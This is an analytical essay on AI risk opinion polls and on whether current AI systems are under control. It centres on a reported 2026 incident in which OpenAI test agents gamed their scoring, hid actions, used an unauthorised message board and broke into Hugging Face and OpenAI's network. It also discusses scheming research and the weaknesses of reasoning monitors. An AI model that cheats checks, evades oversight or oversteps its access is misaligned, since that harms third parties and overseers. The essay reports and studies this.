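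In an AP-NORC poll before the November elections, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Such questions can exaggerate commitment because respondents give up nothing by agreeing. Reuters/Ipsos made respondents choose whether safe development or staying ahead of other countries mattered more, and 73% chose safety.

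### Other countries, and robots with bodies

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. Across all 25 countries, about 34% of people were more concerned than excited and 42% felt both equally (Tech Brew, 2025). The share who were more concerned ranged from about half of adults in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea, which has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country.

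People in poorer countries may be more hopeful about AI. In December 2025 Anthropic used a version of Claude to interview more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries. People in Africa and South Asia were twice as likely as Europeans and Americans to say that nothing about AI worried them, according to The Insider's *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude*, a Russian news report. They also more often saw AI as a way around a shortage of teachers or capital. But everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude, and some people may hold back when the product they are discussing is also the interviewer.

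There is less recent evidence about physical robots, and it shows somewhat less concern. In the European Commission's 2024 survey, over 60% of Europeans had a positive view of robots and AI at work, though the question did not separate the two. American opinions of self-driving cars improved slightly, while concern about AI in general stayed high. The American Automobile Association found that fear of riding in a self-driving car fell between 2023 and 2025. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by 7 points between 2023 and 2026, although Americans still rate human drivers higher.

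### The letters of 2023 and the surveys of researchers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the hopeful letter of 2015, published a more urgent one. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

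In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the March letter, also signed the May statement, which did not require them to change anything they were doing.

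People sign letters they agree with, so surveys are better evidence of what researchers in general believe. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had recently published at six leading AI conferences, and 2,778 people, or about 15%, replied in autumn 2023. The median respondent put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. The median was 10% among respondents whose version of the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause. A disaster from that one cause can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause, so these answers are better read as signs of unease than as calculations. Most respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

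The same team's earlier survey, in the summer before ChatGPT's release, had produced the same medians of 5% and 10%. In that 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, they gave the same chance for 2047. Researchers seem to have concluded from ChatGPT and its rivals that powerful AI would come sooner, but not that it would be more dangerous.

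AI experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI in daily life. In 2024 Pew put its question to about 1,000 AI experts in the United States, and 47% were more excited than concerned, while 15% were more concerned than excited. Pew's Eileen Yam discussed this "night and day" gap in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Pew's results don't contradict those of Grace and colleagues, because an expert can welcome AI in hospitals and offices and still allow a 5% chance of catastrophe.

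### Company leaders ask for a slowdown

The executives mostly argued against slowing down in 2023, but by 2026 several of them were asking for it. In a June 2026 essay Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had upset assumptions about computer security. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help set the pace of automated AI research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

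On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk publicly agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the essay and linked it to his own proposal for a body that would test the most advanced models before release, as Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes*.

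Amodei had rejected similar proposals in 2023. He explained that the models then could not work coherently as agents or do much serious deception or hacking, so there was little to learn from studying them for longer. By 2026, he argued, there was plenty of evidence about how models fail, and an extra year or two could reduce the risk substantially. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on companies using the extra time to work on safety.

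On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would unilaterally delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He still considered a general halt neither feasible nor desirable.

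### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

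The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

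Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reasons to control what an outside evaluator learns about its unreleased models, and it can object to how someone shared information without objecting to the safety concern behind it. Employees may still decide it is wiser to keep quiet. An outsider would need to compare the messages with the policies to judge who was right. Whoever was at fault, the effect on the remaining staff matters when measuring professional concern, because people who fear dismissal are less likely to sign petitions or answer surveys frankly.

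### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's staff expect much faster change from AI than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 American adults, both polled in August. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

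The two groups disagreed much less about the consequences. In both, expecting AI to do more of one's own work was about equally strongly linked to expecting higher unemployment, so much of the gap is about how fast AI will improve. Anthropic's staff deserve to be taken seriously on this because they know its unreleased models, but their careers, and often their money, depend on rapid progress. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 95% of them expected the company to employ more people a year later.

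These questions measured expectations of AI, not fear of it. People who expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery would give the same answer whether they looked forward to the discovery or dreaded an AI capable of it.

### Marketing, distraction and coverage

Some sceptics think the companies' alarm is advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, makes the case against Anthropic's delay in training. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original start date, so nobody outside could confirm that it had moved. Its October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and it had released its new models on schedule. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though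 index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

This is good evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, but weaker evidence that the fear behind it is insincere. The blogger accepts that something probably was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous. Coxon gave up his career in the industry. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The same report notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so not every endorsement was disinterested. If the warnings were meant as advertising, they have done little for the companies' reputations. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

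Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the standard Anthropic's example sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" and objects that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages its rivals to do the same.

Other critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, who had helped expose errors in face-analysis programs, and three co-authors answered the March 2023 letter by pointing to exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* that the rules OpenAI asks for, which apply only to models above some future threshold, would exempt everything it already sells.

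Warnings about existential risk don't seem to distract the public from more immediate harms, though West's point about lobbying is hard to dismiss. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. This fits the answers YouGov collected for Anthropic, in which the three most common fears were loss of jobs, loss of the ability to think for oneself, and misinformation.

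Majority opinion is also weak evidence about the danger itself. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warns against treating *Politico*'s results as a guide to whether AI will cause extinction. Few respondents can have examined the question closely, and many had just heard company executives say they were afraid.

### The drivers against the timing

The economy did not cause the 2023 jump in concern. American unemployment was about 3.5% in both December 2022 and July 2023, while concern rose by 14 points. Science fiction does not explain the jump either, since *The Terminator* came out in 1984.

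ChatGPT's launch did not raise concern immediately either, because Pew's December 2022 survey began twelve days later and found almost no change. Nor can people's own experience of ChatGPT explain the whole jump. By the summer of 2023 only 18% of adults had used it. If 38% of those users were already more concerned than excited, as in the population at large, 62% of them were free to change their minds. Even if every one of them had done so, total concern would have risen by only

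0.62 × 18 ≈ 11 percentage points

At least some of the rise must therefore have come from people who had only heard or read about ChatGPT, and probably most of it did. GPT-4's release, both open letters and Hinton's departure from Google all came between Pew's two surveys, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the rise was due to the technology, the advocates or the news coverage.

The news of 2026 had much less effect. The public had mostly made up its mind before the July break-in and the executives' warnings. By 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed the reports that AI companies wanted to slow down, but the share who thought AI was harming society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos polls, a change small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" was 55% in March and 53% in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of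 Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already held that view in February, about the same share as in AP-NORC's autumn poll.

The news may have changed beliefs about what AI can do. When Morning Consult repeated the question about a Nobel-level discovery in a September survey of 7,613 adults, the share expecting one by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, more than sampling error would explain.

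Worry about jobs better explains why concern keeps rising among the young. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026, compared with a rise from 64% to 71% among all adults. Gallup found that the share of under-30s rose from 62% to 75% in the last year. People at the start of a career have the most years of work to lose, and they use chatbots more than older people do. However, the surveys don't follow the same people over time, so they can't show whether the young people who began to fear for their jobs were the ones who turned against AI.

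## Whether today's general-purpose AI systems are under control

The AI executives who asked for a slowdown in 2026 kept selling their existing models. Their warnings were mostly about future systems and their assurances about present ones, so both could be true. But that July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took days to notice. The break-in is one of the best-documented tests of developers' claims about control, although it didn't happen in a product the public uses.

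### What developers and governments claim

Developers make their claims mainly in the reports they publish with new models and in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The claims are usually narrow. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI said it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming, which means secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to share the developer's. The statement did not cover models still in the laboratory. It also depended on the company's tests, and OpenAI conceded in the same post that models were getting better at recognising tests.

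Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the evaluator METR questioned one report's method but affirmed that the risk was low. He also discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic has since delayed a training run without that commitment, but a company can reverse a voluntary delay more easily than a published commitment.

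The broadest claim that these systems are under control is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, these steps together will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended".

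NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that although Trump called the accord "morally binding", it has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to form the teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

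### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. OpenAI's technical report describes this as a secure environment. The test gave each agent a program with a known weakness and asked it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a piece of hidden data, the "flag". Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

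METR sent two staff members to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

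The attack grew out of the agents' attempt to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag, and they apparently hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. About 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained actions the agents had disguised. The disguises the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they meant to fool the scoring program rather than people.

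OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes several agents that declined to join the attack because it was unethical or outside their task. Another agent hesitated for the same reason, then treated a fellow agent's post of "GO" with a six-minute deadline as authorisation.

Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents on 13 July. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrative control of a group of research computers. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and went public on 21 July. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" that day, according to Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

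By August OpenAI was calling it a "warning shot" and saying it should never have happened. The company also acknowledged earlier signs. In late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

### What the test shows about the product

About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The other 5%, or about 35 agents, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers. But none of them had the protections that surround OpenAI's products, such as standing instructions and software that reviews risky actions.

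When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to compromise its surroundings fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is good evidence that the protections help, although OpenAI did the measuring. But the reduction doesn't show how often protected agents still misbehave. If unprotected agents misbehaved in one hard task out of 20, protected ones might do so in one out of 2,000, or 500 times in a million tasks. Few customers set tasks like ExploitGym's, so the real number should be much lower, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

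Tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. An Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a public road. Hugging Face had no role in OpenAI's evaluation before the agents reached it. Developers also run their most capable models internally, sometimes without ever releasing them, so even a perfect record for the public products would be little evidence that those models are under control.

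### Whether models follow their specification

Developers write down how a model should behave and then train it to comply. In 2025 experiments with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. One model's rate of withholding or distorting relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%, and the other's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. A few serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

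Anthropic reported a similar success in May 2026 in *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test's also improved the score, but it made no difference on separate audits. That December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow settings.

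The July attack shows why it matters whose specification a system follows. The rule OpenAI had programmed required an agent only to submit the right flag, and most of the agents had it days before they stopped. OpenAI had meant them to stay in their sandboxes and either solve the task or give up. Arthur Samuel held that a machine puts out only what people put in, and OpenAI's inquiry supports him in one sense. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that helped to produce the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it. People had put the habit into the model without wanting it, which is the problem Norbert Wiener complained about.

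Anthropic once made an argument like Samuel's about its own model. According to Calvin's list in Mowshowitz, the company told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position. A wrong setting can explain how a model got out but not why it then attacked somebody.

### Whether people can stop them in time

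OpenAI had no difficulty stopping the agents once it knew about them. It shut down the test, blocked all access to the research model, even for its own researchers, and paused some of its training of new models. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents resisted being switched off.

Developers can also stop a model before release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had already announced its plans for the model and faced fierce competition, so the decision is evidence that its tests can change what it does, but also that the training had gone wrong. OpenAI alone decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough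 and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready in November.

The problem in July was that nobody knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI was in the same position as Wiener's factory owner, who didn't know that the bottles were piling up. Eleven days passed between the start of the new message board and the alert that led to a full investigation.

OpenAI has since required automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. A 30-minute limit would have been fast enough in July,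 when the first 50 agents took a few hours to find the message board.

The arrangement depends on the monitor understanding what the models are doing. In a separate review that summer, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't checked the fixes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that such models are becoming harder to monitor.

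None of this helps with a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Potential victims would then have to stop a model themselves, as Hugging Face did.

### Whether harm is rare

OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google counts more than a billion monthly users of its Gemini app. None of this use has led to a catastrophe. If each of OpenAI's users made only one request a week, that would be about 62 billion requests a year, and by the rule of three a year without catastrophe would put the upper limit on the risk at

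3 / 62,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 20 billion requests

The figure is nearly worthless because this kind of use breaks the rule's assumptions. Millions of requests for recipes don't test what an agent will do when it has access to a company's servers.

A rate for agents alone would be more useful, but outsiders don't have either of the numbers needed to calculate it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has the logs needed to count the agent runs that those 80 incidents came from.

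Even with the logs, someone would have to decide what to count. The Hugging Face attack is a single entry on California's list, but 700 agents took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. If the number was 50,000, 1.4% joined the attack. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. A company and a critic could therefore report very different rates for the same week. The higher rate also suggests that agents don't fail independently, and that one that would have behaved well alone may follow the others.

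Public lists of incidents are also flawed because they depend on someone noticing an incident and admitting it, and the events of July made companies more willing to do both. OpenAI found other misbehaviour when it searched its old records. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). METR had already documented dozens more across the major developers and wants companies to log them systematically (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The rise in reported incidents during 2026 may therefore reflect worse behaviour, more use of agents, or better searching.

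Controlled tests avoid the counting problem because the tester knows the number of trials. But a test predicts ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

The report found early signs of the abilities a model would need to escape human control, but not at a level that would allow it to, and wide disagreement about how likely such an escape is. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI did regain it in July. But the report appeared five months before the break-in, so its judgement of current systems doesn't cover the model mainly responsible. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators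 called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

### The case for ordinary safeguards

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without extraordinary measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish what a model can do from how much power people give it. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new systems slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that a system that lacked common sense or followed instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

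On this view, an organisation can keep a model safe without giving it perfect values. It can limit what the model has access to, monitor and audit it, and install fail-safes that work even if the model fails. Factories control welding robots in much the same way, without trying to make them care about workers.

The July attack partly supports them. OpenAI's main remedies were stronger isolation, less internet access, better alarms and clearer rules about who can halt a test. All are familiar to security engineers, and the attack would probably have failed if they had been in place and working.

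But slow adoption didn't protect Hugging Face, because it had never adopted these agents. They took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor's filter depends on a cautious customer deciding what work to give a new model, but in a laboratory the developer is the first user. OpenAI also didn't run its existing monitors on this test, though they covered much of its training and its internal coding agents. If a leading AI company can leave that gap for weeks, less expert organisations will leave gaps too.

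Adoption has also been fast by some measures. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that asking a chatbot for advice is different from letting it run a power station. Their argument is convincing for power stations and hospitals, but weaker for the companies that build the models, which have the most capable systems and strong reasons to hurry.

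### What outside assessors can see and publish

The inquiry into the July attack was unusually open for the industry but quite restricted by other standards. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the two initially planned. They received about 1,300 detailed records and answered seven agreed questions. They could not question the main model or examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies or the later attack on its own network. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing, mostly to run AI agents that read the records for them and were often unreliable.

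OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The company could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note a removal. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording. Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, praised the work but denied that it was independent. One wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated Uber's crash without needing to be invited.

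Anthropic and OpenAI have both since let assessors work inside the company for longer periods. According to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still negotiating in early October for strict control over what assessors could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

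CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
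|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI selects the employees and may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
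| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes | METR may publicly question a redaction | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR has better terms at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but they are not typical of assessors at Anthropic. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and an assessor at the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, needs approval to publish. METR's assessment at OpenAI is narrower than the one it proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

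In September, Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the programme falls short because only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

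Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harshest case against the scheme, though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Its main point, which holds for both companies, is that the developer picks the assessor, agrees the scope and can decline to invite it back. The assessors may still find serious faults, as METR and Redwood did, but the public learns only part of what they find. In that earlier review, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could make cuts to the summary, and the reviewers were not free to mention them.

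The federal government's checks have been no more open. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models, but the administration kept it confidential. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

### What the state laws will add

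Three states are making some of these voluntary arrangements mandatory. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require yearly independent audits, which no other state yet requires.

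How much the public learns will depend on the legal definitions. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack injured nobody. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A company could dispute whether an attack like July's qualifies.

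The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI takes in that much in less than eight minutes, based on the annual revenue of nearly $70 billion that NDTV Profit reports. Cruise's fine was similarly small, and losing its permits hurt it far more.

Incident reports will give regulators a better count of failures, but regulators won't be able to calculate a failure rate from them because the laws don't require developers to report how many tasks their agents perform. Federal crash reports for driverless cars have the same gap, since they don't include mileage. Waymo filled that gap by publishing its own figures, but no AI developer has done the equivalent for its agents. An auditor with access to the logs could calculate failure rates, but the first audits that Illinois requires are more than a year away.
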